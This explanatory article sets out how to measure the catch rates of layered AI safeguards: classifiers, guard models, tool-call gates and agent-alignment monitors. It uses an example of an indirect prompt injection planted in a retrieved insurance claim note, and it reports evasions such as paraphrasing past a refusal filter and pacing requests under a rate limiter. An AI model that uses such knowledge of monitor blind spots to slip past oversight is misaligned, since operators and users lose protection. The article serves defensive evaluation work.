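# Measuring the catch rate of each layer in a multi-layer AI security stack

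## What does the catch rate of one layer measure?

Organisations usually protect their AI systems with several safeguards at once. A company's chatbot may have a filter on what users type, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a check on any action the model proposes, a filter on what the model writes, and monitoring of user accounts. Each safeguard that can stop or flag an attack is a layer, and the layers around one system form its stack. Researchers mostly score a layer by its catch rate, the share of a set of attacks that it stops or flags. People who depend on the system need to know what share of attacks gets past the whole stack, and the layers' separate catch rates do not show this.

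Stacking safeguards is called defence in depth. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy from breaking through the front. The people responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". A 1957 Atomic Energy Commission report, quoted by the NRC (2016), held that the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". In 1965 the commission's chairman applied the phrase "defence in depth" to civilian reactors. Nuclear regulators later required the lines to be effective independently of one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2006 safety principles, reproduced in slides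 from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, call this a necessary element of defence in depth.

Defence in depth is now standard advice for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it may be necessary because individual safeguards have weaknesses, and gives the example of a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors. In an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that developers are already adopting this approach because if one safeguard fails, others may still succeed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) presents the same reasoning through the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each protection is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

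### One request through the stack

The running example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) is an assistant at an Indian insurance company. A claims officer asks it for the status of claim 4471 and whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). To answer, the assistant fetches policy documents and notes on the claim. Suppose somebody has planted a sentence in one of those notes telling the assistant to ignore the policy wording and report the claim as covered. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction arrives in material the system retrieves rather than in what the user types. Suppose also that the assistant has permission to edit claim records.

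The input classifier, usually a smaller model that scores text for danger, reads the officer's question first. The question is harmless, so the classifier lets it pass. The classifier never receives the poisoned note, because the assistant fetches it afterwards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that such filters also read the earlier conversation, since an attacker can spread harmful intent over several turns, but that would not help here.

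The model itself receives more information than any other layer. Its context holds the operator's instructions, the officer's question, the retrieved notes and any earlier turns as one sequence of text. The attack can work because, as Darapaneni and colleagues explain, instructions and documents reach the model through the same channel, with nothing that reliably distinguishes them. The model's training may lead it to disregard the planted sentence, or it may comply.

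If the model complies by proposing an edit to the claim record, the edit goes to a gate on tool calls. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement with a rule layer that matches fixed patterns in the text of the action, one or more judges (language models that read the action and return a verdict), and sometimes a human reviewer. In Yang's experiments, each gate received only the text of the action. Such a gate would receive an update to claim 4471 but not the note that prompted it. If the model only writes a false answer, there is no tool call for the gate to examine.

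The output classifier checks the finished answer before the officer sees it. "The claim is covered" is an ordinary sentence at an insurance company, so a classifier that looks for toxic or dangerous text will pass it. One that compares the answer with the retrieved policy documents might catch it. Account monitoring comes last and looks for signs of malicious use across a user's interactions so that the developer can cut off service. In this case the officer is innocent and the attacker may not have an account.

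So the input classifier misses this attack because it doesn't receive the relevant text, and more training on typed questions wouldn't change that. A low catch rate can result from a layer's position in the stack as much as from its quality.

### Catches, misses, false alarms and leaks

A layer catches an attack when it blocks or flags it, and misses an attack when it lets it through without flagging it. Some gates can also escalate a case to a human reviewer, and evaluators differ on whether to count that as a catch. A false alarm is a harmless request that a layer blocks or flags. The stack's leak rate is the share of attacks that get past every layer.

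Published evaluations use other names for these quantities. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. It distinguishes the Pass Guardrail Rate, which is the miss rate of one external filter, from the Attack Success Rate, which counts only the attempts that get past the filter and draw a harmful response from the model. A system with a mediocre filter can therefore have a very low Attack Success Rate if its model refuses nearly everything, and a reader who confuses the two measures will credit the filter with the model's refusals.

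Yang points out that a stack misses an attack only when every layer misses it, but any single layer can raise a false alarm. Adding a layer without changing the others therefore never raises the leak rate or lowers the false-alarm rate.

A catch rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it, partly because the catch rate depends on a cut-off that the operator chooses. Most classifiers produce a score, and the layer acts when the score is above the cut-off. With the cut-off at zero, the layer catches 100% of attacks because it blocks everything. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sets each monitor's cut-off so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The monitors' catch rates can then at least be compared with one another.

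A layer's catch rate still depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and worded each in three ways, with the aim implied, stated plainly, or stated bluntly. At the same cut-off, Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 15% of the implied versions, 77% of the plain ones and 94% of the blunt ones. Yang's rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns, missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9% in another. The team that maintains the rules had written the easier collection and added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. Both works are 2026 preprints that used test cases written for the purpose by people or language models, so neither gives the catch rate that an operator would see against real attackers.

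### Solo and in-place catch rates

The figures so far are solo catch rates. To measure one, the tester gives the layer every attack in the set and counts how many it catches. In a working stack, most layers don't receive every attack. The in-place catch rate is the share of attacks a layer catches among those that reach it after earlier layers have acted.

Take 1,000 attacks and two layers, A and B, each of which catches 900 of them when tested alone. If A runs first, B receives only the 100 attacks that A missed. Had A removed its 900 at random, B would catch about 90 of the remainder and its in-place rate would match its solo rate. But A removes the attacks that it is good at detecting. If B is good at detecting the same ones, the 100 left over are largely attacks that B also finds hard, and its in-place rate drops, perhaps to 40% or 10%. If B happens to be strong exactly where A is weak,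 the in-place rate rises above 90%. (Who should have the credit for the attacks that both would have caught is a separate problem.)

Layers late in the stack differ from earlier ones in the kind of material they examine, as well as in how that material was selected. An output classifier can examine a harmful response only if the model produced one. Wang and colleagues therefore compute their Pass Guardrail Rate over malicious requests for an input filter and over harmful responses to jailbreak attempts for an output filter, so the two figures have different denominators despite sharing a name.

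Karne's preprint contains the clearest measurement of the gap. It treats the model's own refusal as one layer and measures what a monitor catches among the requests that the model doesn't refuse. Karne drew eight responses to each request from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted the request as answered if at least one response complied. Of the 647 plainly worded requests, the model refused 576 and answered 71. The table gives the share that each of four text classifiers flagged.

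| Classifier | All 647 requests | The 576 that the model refused | The 71 that the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 78% | 39% |

The left-hand column of percentages shows the solo catch rate, which a benchmark would normally report. The right-hand column shows the in-place rate after removing the requests the model refused, and for Llama Guard 3 it is less than half the solo rate. These classifiers read only the request, so an operator would normally run them before the model. For the same reason, the order doesn't change which requests get past both, but it does affect which layer's in-place rate looks poor.

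The ranking also changes, with Llama Guard 3 scoring three points above gpt-oss-safeguard on the full set but four points below it on the answered requests. With only 71 answered requests, four points is about three requests, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one product over the other. The drop from the left column to the right is better supported, because it appears for all four classifiers at all three levels of wording, and Karne replicated the main results with a second model, Qwen3-32B.

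### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for adding layers multiplies their miss rates, assuming that the layers miss attacks independently. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, so together they catch 99%. A third layer of the same quality would raise the total to 99.9%. In general, the product of all the layers' solo miss rates is the independence prediction for the leak rate.

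Some designs for real applications use the formula. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) multiplies the layers' separate bypass probabilities to get the probability of bypassing all of them, and acknowledges that this assumes conditional independence. Yang gives an example for tool-call gates: a rule layer that misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the formula to three layers facing direct injections, which the user types. The model refuses 60% of the attempts, the input classifier catches 70% and the output filter catches 50%, so the predicted leak rate is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

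The rates are illustrative assumptions, but the same calculation shows what happens when a layer cannot see the attack. For an indirect injection such as the poisoned claim note, the model alone lets through 80%. Adding the input classifier lowers this only to 76%, and adding the output filter as well lowers it to 42%. The largest drop, to a predicted 4.2%, comes from adding a separate model that has no permissions, reads the untrusted documents and passes on a structured summary. Even where multiplying the rates is valid, the calculation needs each layer's catch rate for the particular kind of attack, because an average over all kinds will mislead.

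If layer A has a solo miss rate of p1 and layer B behind it has an in-place miss rate of q2, the leak rate of the pair is exactly p1 × q2, however the layers are related, because q2 covers only the attacks that A let through. The independence prediction uses B's solo miss rate, p2, in place of q2, so its only uncertainty is how far p2 differs from q2.

In Karne's data, multiplying the two layers' miss rates underestimates the leak rate by a factor of nearly three. Gemma answered 71 of the 647 plainly worded requests, a miss rate of 11.0%, and Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of the full set. Multiplying these rates predicts a leak rate of 2.5%, or about 16 requests. But Llama Guard 3 missed 65% of the requests that Gemma answered, so the leak rate was about 7.1%, or 46 requests. Ordinary rewording of benchmark requests was enough to produce this gap, without an attack tuned against the pair.

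### How far wrong the prediction can be

Elementary probability limits the error. Call an attack that both layers miss a joint miss. Every joint miss is also one of A's misses and one of B's, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2. For the lower limit, add the two miss rates. The sum counts the joint misses twice, so the share of attacks that at least one layer misses is p1 + p2 minus the joint miss rate. That share cannot be more than 1, and it follows that the joint miss rate is at least p1 + p2 − 1. Where this comes out negative, the lower limit is simply zero. Altogether:

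max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p1, p2)

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks can together catch anywhere from 90% to 100% of them, and the 99% from the multiplication argument is one value in that range. The pair catches 90% if both layers miss exactly the same attacks, so that the second adds nothing, and 100% if each catches everything the other misses. Both cases are consistent with the same two test reports.

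The lower limit on the combined leak rate is above zero only when the layers are weak. When the aim was only implied, Gemma answered 340 of Karne's 647 requests, about 53%, and Llama Guard 3 missed 85%. Given those two rates, the combined leak rate must be between 38% and 53%, and it would be 45% if the layers failed independently. The actual rate was about 50%, close to the upper limit.

If every layer has a 10% miss rate, each added layer divides the leak rate predicted under independence by ten, so the prediction for five layers is one in 100,000. The upper limit stays at one in ten, because a stack's joint miss rate can be as high as the miss rate of its best layer. With the same solo rates, Darapaneni and colleagues' three layers could leak up to 30% instead of the predicted 6%, and Yang's rule layer and judge could leak up to 10.5% instead of 1.4%.

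A tester therefore can't calculate the leak rate from solo scores alone, however precise they are. The tester also needs to know the overlap, meaning how often the layers miss the same attacks. Results are usually reported as one catch rate per layer, which doesn't show which attacks each layer missed. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the security literature on language models had routinely recommended layering but had not measured, for any pair of safeguards, whether the two fail on different inputs. To measure this, a tester has to run both layers on the same attacks and record each layer's verdict on every attack.

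## Which layer gets the credit when several would have caught the same attack?

Suppose a tester runs three layers, A, B and C, on the same 1,000 attacks and records every verdict. Each attack then belongs to one of eight groups, depending on which layers catch it. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Layers that catch the attack | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 30 |
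| C only | 20 |
| A and B | 150 |
| A and C | 50 |
| B and C | 100 |
| A, B and C | 550 |
| None | 50 |

The four groups that include A add up to 800 attacks, so A's solo catch rate is 80%. B's is 83% and C's is 72%. If the layers missed attacks independently, 0.95% of attacks (0.20 × 0.17 × 0.28) would get past all three, or about 9.5 of the 1,000. The stack leaks 50, more than five times as many.

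The stack catches 950 attacks, but the three solo counts add up to 2,350 because 850 of the attacks appear in more than one count. To say what share of the 950 is due to A, an evaluator has to choose a rule for dividing the credit for those 850.

### First catches

The most common rule gives the credit to whichever layer stops the attack first. A working stack's logs follow this rule by default, since later layers never receive an attack that an earlier one has blocked. In the order A, B, C, layer A gets credit for 800 catches, B for 130 of the 200 attacks that get past A, and C for 20 of the remaining 70. In the order C, B, A, layer C gets credit for 720, B for 180 and A for only 50, even though A itself hasn't changed.

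Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured first-catch credit in a real two-layer stack. A guard model reads each request, and the main model can refuse whatever the guard lets through. When the guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed sentence without querying the main model, so a tester can search for that sentence to tell the guard's blocks from the model's refusals. The team sent batches of 100 harmful requests, disguised as code or formal logic, to two open-weight models behind a guard called WildGuard. Of each 100, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals.

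The team then gave the guard the plain request behind each disguise, as some published evaluations do, although a real defender wouldn't have it. The guard blocked 98 of the 100 requests and the models refused about one, so the guard's share of refusals rose to 99%. The models refused so few because only two requests reached them, and nobody can tell from these logs how many of the other 98 they would have refused. Zhang and colleagues point out that the guard's share is a share of the system's refusals, not of the harm the system prevents.

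### Unique catches

Another rule credits a layer only with the attacks that it alone catches. In the example, A has 50 unique catches, B has 30 and C has 20. Testers often measure this by switching off one layer. Without A, leaks rise from 50 to 100, and the increase is A's unique catches.

Counting the catches each layer adds works for one removal at a time. An operator who sees that layer B adds 30 catches and layer C adds 20 might drop both, expecting to lose 50. The loss would be 150, because B and C both catch another 100 attacks that no other layer catches.

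A layer can have a high solo rate but very few unique catches. In Karne's data, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 498 of the 647 plainly worded requests, but Gemma would have refused all except about 25 of those. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when they turned harmful requests into images of text. When a guard that can read images screened requests to the model InternVL3-8B, the guard blocked 99 of 100 and the system refused all 100. With a text-only guard, which blocked none, the model refused 91 by itself. The image-reading guard therefore has 99 first catches but added only about nine refusals.

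The same guard was far more useful in front of Pixtral-12B, a model that answers many of these requests. It cut the attack success rate there from 60% to 2%. A layer's unique catches depend on what surrounds it, so an operator who changes the model needs to measure them again. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents in safety-critical control rooms, also reports that its guardrails' effect depends on the model behind them. Turning on all the guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 percentage points in one condition with GPT-5.4-mini. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to write more of their harmful turns as loose prose, which the guardrails' classifier doesn't detect.

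### Equal shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, removes the effect of order by averaging a layer's first-catch credit over every possible order. Three layers can run in six orders. A gets 800 catches in each of the two orders where it runs first, 200 when it runs second after C, 100 when it runs second after B, and 50 in each of the two where it runs last. The total is 2,000, so A's average over the six orders is about 333.

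A shortcut is to split the credit for each attack equally among the layers that would catch it, since each of them is equally likely to come first in a random order. Each layer gets half the credit if two would catch the attack, and a third if three would. A's value is therefore 50 + 150/2 + 50/2 + 550/3, which is again about 333. The shortcut works as long as one catch is enough to stop an attack and no layer's verdict depends on which other layers are switched on.

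| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo catches | 800 | 830 | 720 | 2,350 |
| First catches, order A, B, C | 800 | 130 | 20 | 950 |
| First catches, order C, B, A | 50 | 180 | 720 | 950 |
| Unique catches | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Shapley value (rounded) | 333 | 338 | 278 | 950 |

The Shapley values add up to the stack's 950 catches and treat the layers evenly, but they can give credit to redundant layers. Suppose the operator installs layer D, an exact copy of C. The stack still catches 950 attacks, because D stops nothing new. But C and D now get credit for about 198 catches each, or 395 together, while A falls to 279 and B to 276. The unique-catch rule correctly gives D zero, but it also gives C zero, even though removing both copies would let another 20 attacks through.

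*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to credit jailbreak attacks for what they contribute to building safer models. It finds that here, too, the attacks with the highest contributions don't necessarily form the best subset.

The totals in the table also help evaluate claims that a stack is more than the sum of its layers. If the layers don't influence one another, the stack catches at least the sum of the unique catches and at most the sum of the solo catches. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that three layers cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% and that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. If a contribution means a layer's unique catches, this is true of any stack with overlapping layers, including the one in the example. If it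 means solo catches, the layers must be helping one another, which is possible in that paper's stack because the input screen passes a warning flag to the output check.

### Matching the rule to the decision

An operator considering removing a layer needs to know how many attacks only that layer catches. An operator choosing a new layer needs to know how many of the attacks missed by the existing stack each candidate would catch. An operator who already has A would gain 130 catches from B and 120 from C, so B's 11-point lead over C in solo rate shrinks to one point. An operator who already has C would gain 200 from A and 180 from B, so A is the better addition despite its lower solo rate.

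Computer security researchers made this argument well before the current AI systems. *ALDR* (2011) warned that a product that tests well alone may add nothing to an organisation's existing defences. *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (Boggs, Du and Stolfo, 2014) tested more than 40 security products on the same attacks. The researchers let virtual machines follow links from spam emails and get infected. For each infection they kept the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the malicious file together, so they could compare how products that examine different material handled the same attack. They grouped the attacks into 36 clusters and counted a cluster as detected only if the product raised an alert for every attack in it.

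The best antivirus product detected 29 of the 36 clusters and the best domain-reputation service detected 22. Together they detected 33. Boggs and colleagues then considered what an organisation with both products should add. Snort, which inspects network traffic, detected 27 clusters, including two of the three that the pair had missed. SpamAssassin, an email filter, detected 31, including all three. SpamAssassin also had the higher solo rate, but solo rates couldn't have shown that it would detect all three missed clusters. With only three clusters left to find, the result illustrates the method more than it reliably ranks the products.

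First catches help decide the order of the layers. The same 50 attacks get through in any order, but the order affects how much work each layer does. If A and B run first, C examines only 70 of the 1,000 attacks, so C is a sensible place for a slow or expensive judge. This may save little work on real traffic, because harmless requests have to pass every layer in any order. It saves more when an early layer can clear a request without sending it on. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe a code scanner at Meta in which a fast first tier settles about 90% of inputs and a slower analysis handles the rest.

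Shapley values are suited to deciding how to share something, such as a fixed budget among the teams that maintain the layers. They are a poor guide to which layer an operator can remove, as the copied layer shows.

### Shadow mode and switching layers off

All these rules depend on which layers would have caught each attack. A tester can find this out by running the stack in shadow mode, in which every layer examines every input and records its verdict without blocking anything. A single run produces the full table of eight groups, and the tester can apply any credit rule afterwards.

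Shadow mode has to let attacks continue so that later layers can examine them. If the attack involves tool calls, the agent has to run in a sandbox where its actions do no damage. In live traffic, nobody knows about the attacks that every layer missed. Shadow mode also works poorly for layers that change what happens next, such as one that rewrites a prompt or removes a retrieved document. If the layer only records what it would have done, the rest of the system never responds to the change.

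The alternative is to run the attacks with different layers switched on and off. Three layers have eight possible combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024, so testers often run only some of them. In the example, the leaks for each combination would be:

| Layers switched on | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| A | 200 |
| B | 170 |
| C | 280 |
| A and B | 70 |
| A and C | 80 |
| B and C | 100 |
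| A, B and C | 50 |

These eight totals are enough to recover the groups. The attacks that only C catches are the 70 that leak past A and B minus the 50 that leak past all three, which gives 20. The attacks that B and C catch but A misses are the 200 that leak past A, minus the 70 that also leak past B and the 80 that also leak past C, plus the 50 that were subtracted twice. That gives 100, as in the original table. A tester who also has shadow-mode data can compare its totals with these, and if they differ by more than chance, the layers are affecting one another.

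A design that takes less testing switches the layers on one after another and credits each with the improvement that follows. This measures first catches in only one order, so it can make a later layer seem useless. *MutMem* (2026) tests defences for an AI agent's stored memory in this way. Without the defences, the system selected poisoned entries for 94 of 100 targets. Adding a signed label to stored entries removed all the poisoned entries from the selected results. Adding a detector next made no difference. A further step that withholds suspicious entries never had anything to withhold, so *MutMem* gives no estimate of how well withholding works.

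The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three layers, three times each. Its system answers questions about UK building regulations, and the attacker plants documents containing wrong values. Six of the seven combinations with at least one layer on met the target for attack success. But every combination that included a check on the finished answer met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and these combinations lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. The thesis concludes that the layers interacted too strongly to isolate the contribution of each. The equal-shares shortcut fails in such a system because a layer's effect depends on which others are on.

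Switching a layer off can also be ambiguous. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied BARBICAN, a gateway for AI agents' tool calls that their own research group built. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a small neural classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, 7,453 reached this classifier. Turning the classifier off could reasonably mean three different things. It changed 674 of the gateway's decisions if the gateway treated those prompts as allowed, 135 if it left them unresolved, and 12 if it followed its built-in fallback.

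The two researchers then left the classifier in place but replaced its answers with a constant. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions and always answering "benign" changed 140, so no classifier in that position could affect more than 152. All 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier there could do no better than one that always answers "malicious". Installing a much stronger classifier there changed only 16 decisions, compared with 1,015 when it was installed in an earlier stage, where it influences how inputs are routed.

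Most of the 674 decisions credited to the classifier were due to the gateway's rule for unresolved inputs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that 16 of 19 layered defences measured contributions by removing or isolating components, while only one stated what happened to the removed component's inputs. They recommend also testing with the component's output replaced by constant answers. BARBICAN may be an extreme case, since about 97% of the inputs reaching its classifier were attacks. In a simulated stack of public classifiers, where attacks and harmless inputs were nearly balanced at that stage, removal and constant answers had effects of similar size.

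### Which defence closes which threat

In the June 2026 preprint *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) switched families of defences on and off to find out which kinds of attack each one stops. The targets are four small programs that imitate a chatbot. The first has no defences. The second has only a refusal filter, a rule layer with eight text patterns for known jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt. The third has only budget controls, which cap response length, allow a single model and limit each internet address to five requests per second. The fourth has both the filter and the budget controls, and also requires authentication for the list of tools and removes credentials from text.

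A scanner sent 17 fixed probes covering five of the major AI application risk categories listed by OWASP, a software security organisation. It tried each probe in several places and recorded a finding whenever the target behaved unsafely, so one probe could produce several findings.

| Category | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
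| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (such as open access to tools) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System-prompt leaks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The target with budget controls doesn't include the refusal filter, so the totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0 don't come from adding one defence after another. On its own, the filter removes 15 findings. The budget controls remove 34, including findings in both categories that the filter covers. Crediting the filter first gives it 15 findings and the budget controls 19, while crediting the budget controls first gives them all 34 and the filter none.

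That second split makes no sense as a description of jailbreak protection, because none of the budget controls detects jailbreaks. Maiorano designed them to stop excessive consumption. But the scanner sent all its probes from one address in quick succession, and the rate limiter rejected everything after the first five requests in a second. Jailbreaks, attempts to extract the system prompt and multi-step attempts to obtain sensitive information all failed for this reason.

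A later test confirmed the explanation. Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 prompts and 300 paraphrases to the same targets. At full speed, the target with budget controls appeared to block at least 98% of them. With a pause of 0.3 seconds between requests, it blocked none. An attacker willing to wait would get the second result. Maiorano also warns that a company might later raise the limit for heavy users and unknowingly reopen a security hole unrelated to cost.

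Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased each of the 60 prompts five times to test the refusal filter, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the trigger words. The filter's block rate fell from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to 0% for system-prompt leaks. The starting rates were low, even though the same filter had eliminated every finding in these two categories in the 17-probe test. The groups were also small. The 25% for system-prompt leaks was two prompts out of eight.

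Maiorano's experiment provides no evidence that budget controls resist paraphrasing. Maiorano concludes that they do because their block rate didn't fall, but the rate was already zero before the attacks were paraphrased. It is still reasonable to expect a rate limiter to ignore wording, given how it works.

Another target put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack. It blocked prompts at the same rates as the refusal filter alone, and Maiorano reports that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable. However, the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal phrase or the server returned a rejection code. Gemini could have refused in different wording and not been counted, so we can't infer much about the model from this result.

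The main results come from a single author's tests of imitation chatbots, using 17 probes. Ten repetitions gave identical counts, which shows that the programs are deterministic but not how real applications would behave. Maiorano also didn't run every combination of defences. The full stack adds tool authentication and credential removal at the same time, so authentication gets the credit for closing the excessive-agency category because of its purpose, not because its effect was measured separately.

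### Two detectors in LlamaFirewall

Chennabasappa and colleagues report results for two of LlamaFirewall's components separately and together, which is enough to work out the overlap in what they catch. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for jailbreak phrasing in user messages and in the material that tools return. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model, here Llama 4 Maverick, to check whether an agent's reasoning and actions have drifted from the user's goal. The team ran both on stored transcripts from ten models in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out everyday tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert them.

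| Configuration | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detector | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 only | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck only | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

The agents resist most of the attacks on their own, so the detectors matter for the 17.63% that would otherwise succeed. PromptGuard 2 misses 42.7% of these and AlignmentCheck misses 16.4%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 7.0%, and the overall attack success rate would be 1.23%. The measured rate is 1.75%, about 1.4 times as high. If PromptGuard 2 had missed every attack that AlignmentCheck missed, the rate would have stayed at 2.89%, the same as for AlignmentCheck alone. Adding PromptGuard 2 therefore helps, but less than it would if the misses were independent.

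Out of every 1,000 attacks, about 176 succeed without detectors, and AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2 together stop 159 of those. Both detectors catch about 90 of the 159, only AlignmentCheck catches 58, and only PromptGuard 2 catches 11. PromptGuard 2 would get credit for 101 catches if it ran first and 11 if it ran second, and its Shapley value, the average of the two, is about 56. An operator who already uses AlignmentCheck would weigh the 11 extra catches against a drop of 0.4 percentage points in completed tasks.

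This calculation is possible because the team applied the detectors to finished transcripts, much as in shadow mode, so neither could change what the other received. The team also scored the detectors generously, counting a flag anywhere in a transcript as a successful defence even if the attack had already succeeded by then. All the attacks used one template, "important instructions", which the team describes as a narrow class. PromptGuard 2 looks for explicit, recognisable phrasing, so its share of the catches could be quite different against attackers who avoid such phrasing.

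## Why do different layers miss the same attacks?

The miss correlation φ summarises how often two layers miss together. To calculate it, a tester runs both layers on the same attacks and gives each layer a 1 for every attack it misses and a 0 for every attack it catches. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores.

The average of a layer's column is its solo miss rate, p1 for one layer and p2 for the other. Multiplying the two scores for each attack gives 1 for a joint miss and 0 otherwise, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p1·p2 from that average gives the covariance of the two columns. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a column of 0s and 1s with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

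joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The product p1·p2 is the share of attacks that both layers would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest of the formula is the difference between the actual share and that prediction. In the invented example with layers A, B and C, A misses 20% of the attacks, B misses 17%, and 7% get past both. If the misses were independent, only 3.4% would get past both. The difference is 0.036 and the square root is 0.150, so φ is 0.036 divided by 0.150, or 0.24.

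The table shows the joint miss rate for two layers with equal solo miss rates.

| φ | Each layer misses 10% | Each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even when the correlation between layers' misses is small, assuming independence causes a larger relative error for strong layers than for weak ones. At φ = 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through nearly twice as many as independence predicts, while two that each miss 1% let through about eleven times as many.

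φ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 50%, φ can't exceed 0.33, and it has that value when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. The general ceiling is √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))), where p1 is the lower miss rate. Yang therefore reports each φ alongside its share of the ceiling. The formula for the joint miss rate also assumes that both layers examine the same input. As *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* warns, a layer that rewrites a prompt changes what the next layer receives.

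### Difficulty alone creates overlap

Engineers who write software for aircraft, railways and reactors met this problem decades ago. To protect against programming errors, some projects had separate teams write programs to the same specification. The system ran all the programs on each input and took a majority vote, a method called N-version programming. Engineers estimated the reliability of such systems by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently.

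Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. In their model, every input has a difficulty, θ. It is the share of programs that would fail on that input if a large population of programmers each wrote one. Two programs chosen at random from this population fail independently on any given input, so the chance that both fail on it is θ². The joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of θ², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

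joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming two layers miss attacks independently, the predicted share of attacks that both miss is the square of the average miss rate. This prediction is correct only if every attack is equally difficult to catch, and otherwise it is too low.

The same reasoning applies to layers and attacks. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 attacks are easy and 500 are hard. Layers A and B each miss 1% of the easy attacks and 39% of the hard ones, and for any given attack, whether A misses it doesn't affect whether B does. Each layer misses 20% overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts a joint miss rate of 4%. But A misses five easy attacks and 195 hard ones. B then misses 76 of those 195 hard attacks (39%) and almost certainly none of the five easy ones. The joint miss rate is 7.6%, and φ is 0.23.

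In this example, an attack that gets past A is very likely to be hard, and B is also bad at hard attacks. The layers don't influence each other and share no flaw. If the tester calculated φ separately for the easy attacks and the hard attacks, it would be zero in both groups. Researchers use this kind of grouping to separate difficulty from other causes of overlap, though they have to estimate the difficulty of real attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, difficulty accounts for much of the overlap among jailbreak defences.

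The error can be far larger when hard inputs are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a toy case with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a 0.0034% chance that both fail together. The true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

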